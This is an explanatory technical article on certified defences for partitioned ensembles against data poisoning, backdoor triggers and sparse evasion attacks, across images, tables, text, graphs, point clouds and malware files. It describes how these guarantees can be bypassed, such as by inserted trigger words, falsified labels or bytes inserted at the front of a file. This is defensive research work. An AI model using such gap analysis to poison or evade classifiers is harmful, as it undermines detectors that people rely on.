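Hammoudeh and Lowd report that FPA certifies 41.0% of CIFAR-10 predictions against 1.25 million arbitrarily altered pixels. These predictions have a radius of at least 25, so the attacker may alter 25 pixel positions in each of the 50,000 training images, for a total of 1.25 million pixels. The attacker may also alter the same 25 positions in the test image. For Weather, 35.1% of predictions have a radius of at least 7, which covers 21 million values across about three million training rows.

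The calculation is correct, but it requires all the altered pixels to lie in the same 25 positions. An attacker who alters one pixel in each of 26 training images, always in a different position, exceeds a radius of 25 with only 26 changed pixels. The claim therefore fits a broken or captured sensor much better than scattered tampering. It also comes from an ensemble of 180 submodels, a size at which clean accuracy is below 60%.

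### Keeping the columns apart during training

The guarantee against falsified training data requires an unaffected submodel to be exactly the same with or without the attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore require deterministic submodels, whose outputs depend only on their training data, their feature group and the input. An evasion certificate has a weaker requirement, because the submodels are already fixed when the attack begins.

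Fixing one random seed for the whole program may not be enough. If the submodels train one after another and draw from the same stream of random numbers, a falsified column can make the submodel that uses it train for longer and draw more numbers. Every later submodel then starts from different random numbers. Giving each submodel its own fixed seed prevents this.

Feature selection can also mix the groups. Suppose the company ranks 100 columns by how well each one predicts failures, then deals them out to the submodels in that order. An attacker can move the column in 90th place to first by falsifying it to match the failure records. The 89 columns ahead of it then each drop one place, so every group changes.

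Cleaning the data can have the same effect. If the company discards every training row with an implausible value in any column, one sensor's readings can determine which rows all the submodels learn from. The same problem arises when parties match their customer records and drop every customer missing from any party's list.

Tuning needs similar care, because a false column that influences the choice of division can change every submodel. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept falsified values in the validation data used to choose the division, but their theorem takes the division as given. The designer can avoid this problem by making shared choices with data the attacker cannot reach and tuning each submodel using only its own columns.

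A second test checks all of this by falsifying one column throughout the training data, rerunning the whole procedure, including cleaning and tuning, and comparing the new submodels with the originals. Only the submodel that uses that column should differ. The test takes minutes with boosted trees on tabular data. For image networks that are slow to train, a few training steps per submodel are enough to reveal many of these faults.

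### Why one false label can change every vote

Dividing the columns does not protect the labels, because every submodel trains on the same ones. Suppose each pump submodel copies the label of the past row closest to today's in its own column. If the same past row is closest in all five columns and its label is "sound", the vote is 5–0 for "sound" and the radius is 2, but changing that one label to "failing" makes the vote 5–0 for "failing".

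Real submodels usually depend less on one example than the proof assumes, because the proof has to allow for the worst case. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore assume genuine labels in their main results and propose two remedies for cases where the attacker can change them.

One remedy is to divide the training examples as well as the features among the submodels. Each submodel trains on its own features from its own share of the examples, so an altered label can affect only one submodel. The radius formula stays the same, but r is now the total number of altered features and labels. A radius of 3 could cover two altered features and one altered label.

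With 25 submodels on CIFAR-10, this leaves each one with 2,000 training images and about 41 pixels per image, so together they use only 4% of the pixel values in the training set.

The other remedy divides only the labels. Each submodel receives its columns from every row but labels for only its own share of the rows, and uses semi-supervised learning to learn from the rest. This keeps feature values that the first remedy discards, and it doesn't weaken the guarantee, which already covers an attacker who falsifies a column in every row.

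Labels are still scarce. With 115 submodels on CIFAR-10, each has about 435 labelled images, or 43 per class. With 21 submodels on Ames, each has about 126 labelled houses.

Hammoudeh and Lowd did not measure how much accuracy either remedy loses. As a rough guide, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 70% when the training images are divided among 50 submodels that each use every pixel, and about the same when the pixels are divided among 55 submodels that each train on every image. Dividing both would presumably give considerably lower accuracy.

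The guarantee also depends on the rule that assigns rows to submodels. Hammoudeh and Lowd's formal statement lets this rule use a row's features and label. But then falsifying one column could move rows between submodels and change every submodel. Even one false label could affect two submodels, the one that loses the row and the one that gains it. The guarantee holds if the rule uses something the attacker cannot change, such as a fixed row number.

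### Other guarantees that cover training and test data

RAB, short for "robustness against backdoors", is an older method by Weber and colleagues. It trains many models, each on a copy of the training data with random noise added to every value, and combines their predictions. Its guarantee limits the total size of the attacker's changes. If δᵢ is the change to training example i, the prediction is safe when

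√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < b,

where ‖δᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared changes in that example. The largest b reported for CIFAR-10 is at most 3. If each of a pixel's three colour values runs from 0 to 1, turning a black pixel white adds 3 to the sum, so three such pixels anywhere in the 50,000 images reach the limit.

In principle, RAB also covers small changes to every pixel, which FPA does not. But the training set contains about 154 million colour values. If all of them change equally, a b of 3 allows each to change by only 0.00024, about a sixteenth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

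*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) allows separate limits on how many training examples are corrupted, how much each one is changed, the changes to labels and the change to the test input. The method trains each model on a small random sample of the examples, called a bag, and can add noise to the features, labels and test input.

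An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One example is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. If an attack can shift the distribution of noisy data by at most 20% in total variation, it can shift each label's share of the vote by at most 20 percentage points, so a lead of 70% to 20% is safe. Rose and Oprea combine several f-divergences to get tighter guarantees.

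Bagging is the main improvement over RAB. If the attacker corrupts 600 of 60,000 examples, a bag of 100 contains one corrupted example on average, while each RAB model trains on all 600. With bagging, the noise therefore has to mask the effect of far fewer corrupted examples.

Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, where the attacker could change each corrupted image by at most the equivalent of turning one black pixel white. RAB's guarantee became trivial once the attacker could corrupt more than 0.5% of the training images, while theirs still certified over 45% of the test images at 2%. However, the two digits are about equally common, so always giving the same answer would be right about half the time.

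When the attacker could also change labels, some predictions on these digits were certified against corruption of up to 3.5% of the training set. But adding noise to the labels beat plain bagging only on two-class tasks. The guarantees also require a lot of computation, since Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false.

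Bagging does not help against a captured sensor, which corrupts every example in every bag. FPA covers any change to a few columns in all rows, while the f-divergence framework covers limited changes to any columns in a few rows. Rose and Oprea used RAB and plain bagging as baselines and did not test FPA.

### What lies outside the radius

Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by a barely visible amount changes all 1,024 features. No FPA certificate covers this attack, however small the changes, because the number of changed features a certificate can tolerate (r) cannot exceed half the number of submodels (T). A company that expects slight changes to many readings needs another defence.

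A certificate does not predict what happens when the attacker changes more than r features. Even a prediction with r = 0, or one that loses its certificate because of a leak, may survive some attacks. Testing with real attacks gives some evidence of how well such predictions resist them.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) presents one of the stronger sparse attacks. The attack keeps one set of numbers for the new pixel values and another that ranks the positions to alter. At each step, it improves both sets using the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the error, and then alters only the highest-ranked pixels. If the chosen positions stay the same for three steps without success, it starts again with a new random ranking.

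They combined two versions of this attack with Sparse-RS, a random-search attack that needs only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail. The next table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the certified accuracy of FPA with 115 submodels, strided groups and a plurality vote.

| Model | Type of result | Clean accuracy (%) | 10 pixels changed (%) | 20 pixels changed (%) |
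|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Survived the attacks | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Network trained on attacked images | Survived the attacks | 89.8 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| FPA, T = 115 | Certified | 62.4 | 51.2 | 40.0 |

Zhong and Liu trained a separate network for each pixel count in the second row. Both networks are 27 points more accurate than FPA on clean images and have higher scores under attack. But a better attack could lower those scores, whereas no attack within the stated limits can lower FPA's certified accuracy. These networks also have no guarantee against falsified training data.

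An uncertified network's accuracy can fall sharply when the attack changes. One network in Zhong and Liu's tests, trained against an older sparse attack called PGD₀, kept 61.1% accuracy when PGD₀ changed 20 pixels but only 4.5% against the combined attacks. Even their own best network kept 81.7% against one version of Sparse-PGD but 61.8% against Sparse-RS. A tester who used only gradient-based attacks would have overestimated its robustness by about 20 points.

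Zhong and Liu did not attack any partitioned ensembles, so their results do not show how far FPA's true robustness exceeds its certificates. Sparse-RS would be a natural first attack to try, since it also works on boosted trees, which have no gradients.

Because the groups are disjoint, the tester can also search more directly by attacking each submodel separately. Setting each of a pixel's three colour values to its minimum or maximum gives eight extreme colours. Trying all eight at all 1,024 positions takes 8,192 submodel runs per image, since each change requires rerunning only the submodel that uses that pixel.

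Suppose 25 submodels vote 17–8 between two labels. The lead is 9, so r = 4, and the attacker must change five votes to change the prediction. Suppose the search also finds that a single extreme pixel can change the votes of only two of the 17 winning submodels. The attacker then needs one pixel for each of those two votes and at least two for each of the other three, which makes at least eight in total. The prediction would therefore survive any seven changes to extreme colours. This is not a certificate for seven pixels, because another colour might change a vote that the extreme ones did not.

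## Applying the method to text, graphs, point clouds and program files

A pump table has the same five columns in every row, and a CIFAR-10 image always has 1,024 pixels. A sentence, a social network, a laser scan and a program file have no such fixed list of features. An attacker can insert, delete or reorder their parts, as well as alter them.

Suppose the water company also classifies its engineers' notes and assigns the words to three submodels in turn. For the note "pump seven is running quietly today", the first submodel receives "pump running", the second "seven quietly" and the third "is today". Inserting "now" at the front moves every other word one place, so the first submodel receives "now is today", the second "pump running" and the third "seven quietly". One inserted word has changed all three inputs, so the radius is 0 however the submodels vote.

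### Grouping by content

The remedy is to assign each word to a group based on the word itself. A hash function turns the word into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by the number of groups determines the group. If the hash is simply the number of letters and there are three groups, "pump", "running" and "quietly" leave a remainder of 1, while "seven", "is" and "today" leave 2. "Now" leaves 0, so inserting it changes only group 0, which was empty. Real systems use functions such as MD5, which spread words more evenly.

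An inserted or deleted word touches one group. Replacing "quietly" with "loudly" touches two, because one word leaves the group for 1 and another enters the group for 0. Each touched group can change one vote, and each changed vote can reduce the vote gap by two. An attacker who makes i insertions or deletions and s substitutions therefore cannot change the prediction as long as

i + 2s ≤ ⌊gap/2⌋.

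A gap of 8 covers four insertions, or two substitutions, or two insertions and one substitution. If every change may be a substitution, the method certifies ⌊gap/4⌋ changes, half as many as for insertions. Fixed groups avoid this halving, so they are better when the input has fixed features.

Reordering the words doesn't move any of them to another group, but it may still change a submodel's output. Sorting each group's words into a fixed order prevents this, but it also discards meaning, because "the valve leaks, not the pump" and "the pump leaks, not the valve" become the same text.

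### Separate submodels or one shared model

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate language model on each group of words. PGNNCert, from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), also trains separate models, each on its own part of every graph. Other methods run one shared model on each group and count its answers as votes. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does this for point clouds, *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) for program files, and *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) for graphs. *AGNNCert* (2025) builds on *GNNCert*.

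| Method | What goes into a group | Who votes | Attack covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGuard | Words, by hash | Separate submodels | Trigger words in training and test texts |
| GNNCert | Edges and node features, by hash | One shared model | Altered test graph |
| AGNNCert | Edges, by hash | One shared model | Altered test graph |
| PGNNCert | Edges, by hash | Separate submodels | Altered training graphs |
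| PointCert | Points, by hash | One shared model | Altered test cloud |
| DRSM | Bytes, by position | One shared model | One altered stretch of a test file |

Whether to train a separate submodel for each group of features or one model for all groups depends partly on the data. Words recur from text to text, so a submodel can learn what the words in its own group mean. The exact coordinates of a scanned point rarely recur, so separate submodels would learn nothing different from one another. For point clouds, it makes more sense to train one model, once, that can classify any small sample of points.

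A shared model loses the protection against altered training data because it learns from every group, so a single falsified training example can influence all of its votes. *AGNNCert* acknowledges that a poisoned model may weaken its guarantee.

### Text

TextGuard defends against backdoor attacks that use words as the trigger. It assigns each word to a group by its MD5 hash, sorts the words within each group and trains one copy of the language model BERT on each group.

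TextGuard's radius is measured in distinct trigger words. Inserting "cf" twenty times counts as one change, however many training texts are poisoned, because every "cf" goes to the same group. Deep partition aggregation divides the texts but keeps each text's words together, so it has to count every poisoned text. On HSOL, a set of short messages labelled toxic or normal, poisoning 1% of the 5,823 training texts affects about 58 of them, so deep partition aggregation would need well over 100 parts. With one trigger word at this poisoning rate, it certified 12.4% of the test texts, while TextGuard certified 62.3%.

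The guarantee covers trigger words that the attacker inserts, but not ones that replace existing words. If the attacker replaces a different word with "cf" in each training text, the replaced words will come from many groups, and every submodel's training data may change.

The table gives TextGuard's certified accuracy on HSOL with seven groups. The messages average 14 words, so each submodel receives about two words per message. In the first two columns of results, 10% of the training texts were relabelled "toxic".

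| Trigger words | Undefended BERT, labels changed (%) | TextGuard, labels changed (%) | TextGuard, genuine labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9 | 76.1 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 15.3 |

The undefended figures were measured under an actual attack, while TextGuard's are guaranteed minimums. All the figures are for normal messages only, because the simulated attacker tries to get messages classified as toxic. A program that always answered "normal" would score 100% on this test, so the table is little evidence of how well TextGuard recognises toxic messages.

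False labels remain a weakness, as they are for tables. Pei and colleagues simulated them by relabelling randomly chosen training texts. An attacker who chose the texts carefully might do more damage. With 30% relabelled, TextGuard classified only 39.0% of the normal messages correctly, even when they contained no trigger.

Pei and colleagues also certify more from the same votes. A backdoor uses the same trigger words in every test text, so it corrupts the same groups each time. Suppose five submodels classify three texts correctly, each by a 3–2 vote. Submodels 1, 2 and 3 vote for the right label on the first text, submodels 3, 4 and 5 on the second, and submodels 1, 2 and 4 on the third. Each text has a certified radius of 0. But corrupting any single group can change at most two of the three predictions, so at least one stays right.

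For a whole test set, the method calculates the accuracy for every set of groups that could be corrupted and takes the lowest. With seven groups and two trigger words, there are 21 such sets. On HSOL with genuine labels, this raised certified accuracy from 33.3% to 40.0% for two trigger words and from 10.8% to 15.3% for three. The same calculation would work for the pump table if an attacker controlled the same sensors in every row. It guarantees a minimum accuracy for the test set as a whole but does not identify which predictions are safe.

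Pei and colleagues recover much of the lost clean accuracy by giving up the guarantee. Each submodel reads the whole test text in its original order, and training confines only suspected trigger words to single groups. Clean accuracy on HSOL is then 92.4%, compared with 95.4% for ordinary BERT. An attack designed to spread three trigger words over three groups left 87.3% of the targeted messages correctly classified when the labels were genuine, far above the certified 15.3%.

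### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as accounts that follow one another. Each node has features, such as the details in a profile. A graph neural network computes a set of numbers for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, usually over several rounds. It can then classify single nodes or the whole graph.

GNNCert classifies whole graphs. It hashes the edges into one set of groups and the nodes' features into another, and runs the shared model on every combination. With ten edge groups and five feature groups there are 50 votes. A changed edge appears in five of them and a changed node's features in ten. If the lead can survive 20 changed votes, the prediction therefore survives four changed edges or two changed nodes. (The summary of this method in *AGNNCert* swaps the two divisors.)

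*AGNNCert* hashes only the edges, using the numbers of the two nodes each edge joins. For whole-graph classification, it removes any node left without edges from each subgraph, so changing a node's features affects at most one subgraph per edge of that node. On PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, this method certified up to 15 changes, compared with 7 for GNNCert when both edges and features could change.

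A new node with 100 edges could still reach 100 subgraphs. AGNNCert's second version therefore treats every edge as two one-way edges and assigns each to a subgraph by hashing the node it leaves. A node can influence others only through its outgoing edges, and these now all lie in one subgraph, so a new node can change only one vote, however many edges it has.

Both versions depend on node numbers that the attacker cannot change. Account numbers are usually stable, but a graph of a program may number the statements in order, so one inserted line would renumber all the statements after it. Assigning words to submodels by position has the same problem. *AGNNCert* raises it for tools that compare two programs, but it could also affect a classifier that looks for vulnerable code.

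The proof has a larger gap when the task is to classify a single node. Every subgraph keeps the features of all the nodes, including the one being classified, so an attacker who edits that node's features can affect every vote. The theorem makes no exception for this case, but its proof shows only that a node without outgoing edges cannot influence *other* nodes. This matters for *AGNNCert*'s own example, in which the owners of fake accounts edit their profiles to avoid detection.

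Submodels that all see the features of the node they are classifying will often agree, which helps to explain some very high certified accuracies. *AGNNCert* reports about 70% certified accuracy on nodes against 200 changes, a radius that requires at least 400 subgraphs. On a much larger network of Amazon products, dividing the graph into 80 subgraphs lowered clean accuracy from 72% to 68% and increased the time for a test run from 1.1 seconds to 107 seconds.

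PGNNCert uses the same two divisions but trains a separate network on each set of subgraphs, to cover altered training graphs. On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,995 papers, its node-based version with 60 submodels had a clean accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 73% for an ordinary network. It certified 58.8% of the test nodes against 25 changes. A changed edge counts as two changes in this version because its two directions can alter the training data of two submodels. The certificate therefore covers 25 nodes or 12 edges. It cannot cover changes to the features of a labelled training node, which all 60 submodels receive.

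Whole-graph classification has no such shared features, and its certified accuracy falls much faster. The table shows Li and colleagues' results on DD, a set of protein graphs in two classes, for the edge-based version with the default 60 submodels. An ordinary network reaches 80% clean accuracy.

| Training edges changed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (%) | 79.2 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 6.3 |

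Always predicting the more common class would be right for at least half of the graphs, so the certificates for ten edges are less useful than a constant prediction. The budget is also small for an attack on training data, because it covers the changed edges in all the training graphs together, which contain about 420,000 edges.

### Point clouds

A point cloud is a set of points in space, such as the output of a car's laser scanner. The points have no natural order, so PointCert assigns each one to a group by hashing its coordinates and, if recorded, its colour. The shared model then produces one vote for each non-empty group. Moving a point deletes it from one group and adds it to another, so it counts as a substitution and can change two votes.

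Each cloud in ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes, has 10,000 points. With 400 groups, the model classifies about 25 points at a time. Zhang and colleagues certified 79% of the test clouds against any combination of 50 added, deleted or moved points, so clean accuracy must be at least 79%. Two earlier defences, based on random noise and random sampling, certified none against 50 such changes, although they had been tuned to similar clean accuracy.

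Fifty moved points can change 100 of the 400 votes, so these predictions must have led by about 200 votes or more. The same lead would protect against 100 changed points if the attacker could only add or only delete points. Even a unanimous vote protects against at most 100 moved points, or 1% of the cloud.

Results depend considerably on how the shared model is trained. A model trained on complete clouds does poorly when given only 25 points, and the 79% comes from a model trained on the small groups. For users who cannot retrain the model, Zhang and colleagues put a second network in front of it that tries to reconstruct the complete cloud from each group. This certified more than using the original model alone, but less than retraining it.

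Shifting every point slightly changes nearly every hash, so the certificate no longer applies. The predictions may well stay the same, since the model was trained on arbitrary samples of points. Deleting thousands of points is more harmful because each group becomes very small. In tests of deletion attacks, the older defence that draws random samples did better than PointCert because its samples always contain the same number of points.

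### Program files

In malware detectors that read raw bytes, scattering the bytes among groups would break up the instructions they form. DRSM therefore cuts the first two megabytes of a file into consecutive windows and classifies each with the same network, MalConv. This adapts the idea behind the patch defences for images. An altered stretch of p bytes can overlap at most ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 windows, where w is the window size and the brackets mean rounding up, so a stretch no longer than one window can change at most two votes.

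MalConv alone had a clean accuracy of 98.6%. The table shows how much the windows lower that accuracy and how many test files have certificates against changes in any two windows.

| Windows | Approximate window size (KB) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 98.2 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 97.8 | 40.9 |
| 12 | 171 | 95.9 | 46.2 |
| 16 | 128 | 93.3 | 49.2 |
| 20 | 102 | 91.2 | 52.7 |
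| 24 | 85 | 90.2 | 54.0 |

With eight windows, clean accuracy falls by less than one point. A program that always answered "malware" would have a certified accuracy of about 50%, because malware makes up about half of the data from which the test files come. Only the last two rows beat that, by at most four points, and their certificates cover much shorter stretches than those in the rows above.

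Saha and colleagues count a tie as malware, which also affects the four-window result. Two changed votes can turn a unanimous 4–0 into a 2–2 tie, which leaves a malware file's label unchanged but flips a harmless file's, so no harmless file can be certified in that row. Separate figures for malware and harmless files would be more useful, because attackers mostly want malware to pass as harmless.

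DRSM's stated threat model includes adding bytes, but splitting a file into windows by position protects only against bytes added at the end. A byte inserted at the front shifts every later byte and may change all the windows. Tests with real attacks are consistent with this. Appending bytes at the end fooled MalConv on 82.5% of the malware files tried and the four-window version of DRSM on 10%. An attack that lengthens the header at the start of the file fooled MalConv on 98% and some versions of DRSM on up to 72%.

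A successor, *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), also uses non-overlapping chunks and gives separate certificates for overwritten and inserted bytes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) continues the work on smoothed malware classifiers.

*RS-Del* (2023) avoids fixed boundaries by voting over copies of the input with random parts deleted. An early version, *Certified Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, applied this to MalConv by deleting bytes or chunks of a program. If a random deletion removes an inserted byte, the remaining copy could also have come from the original file, so the shift that byte caused no longer matters. The certificate can therefore cover a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions anywhere in the file. Like randomized ablation, *RS-Del* gives probabilistic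 guarantees.
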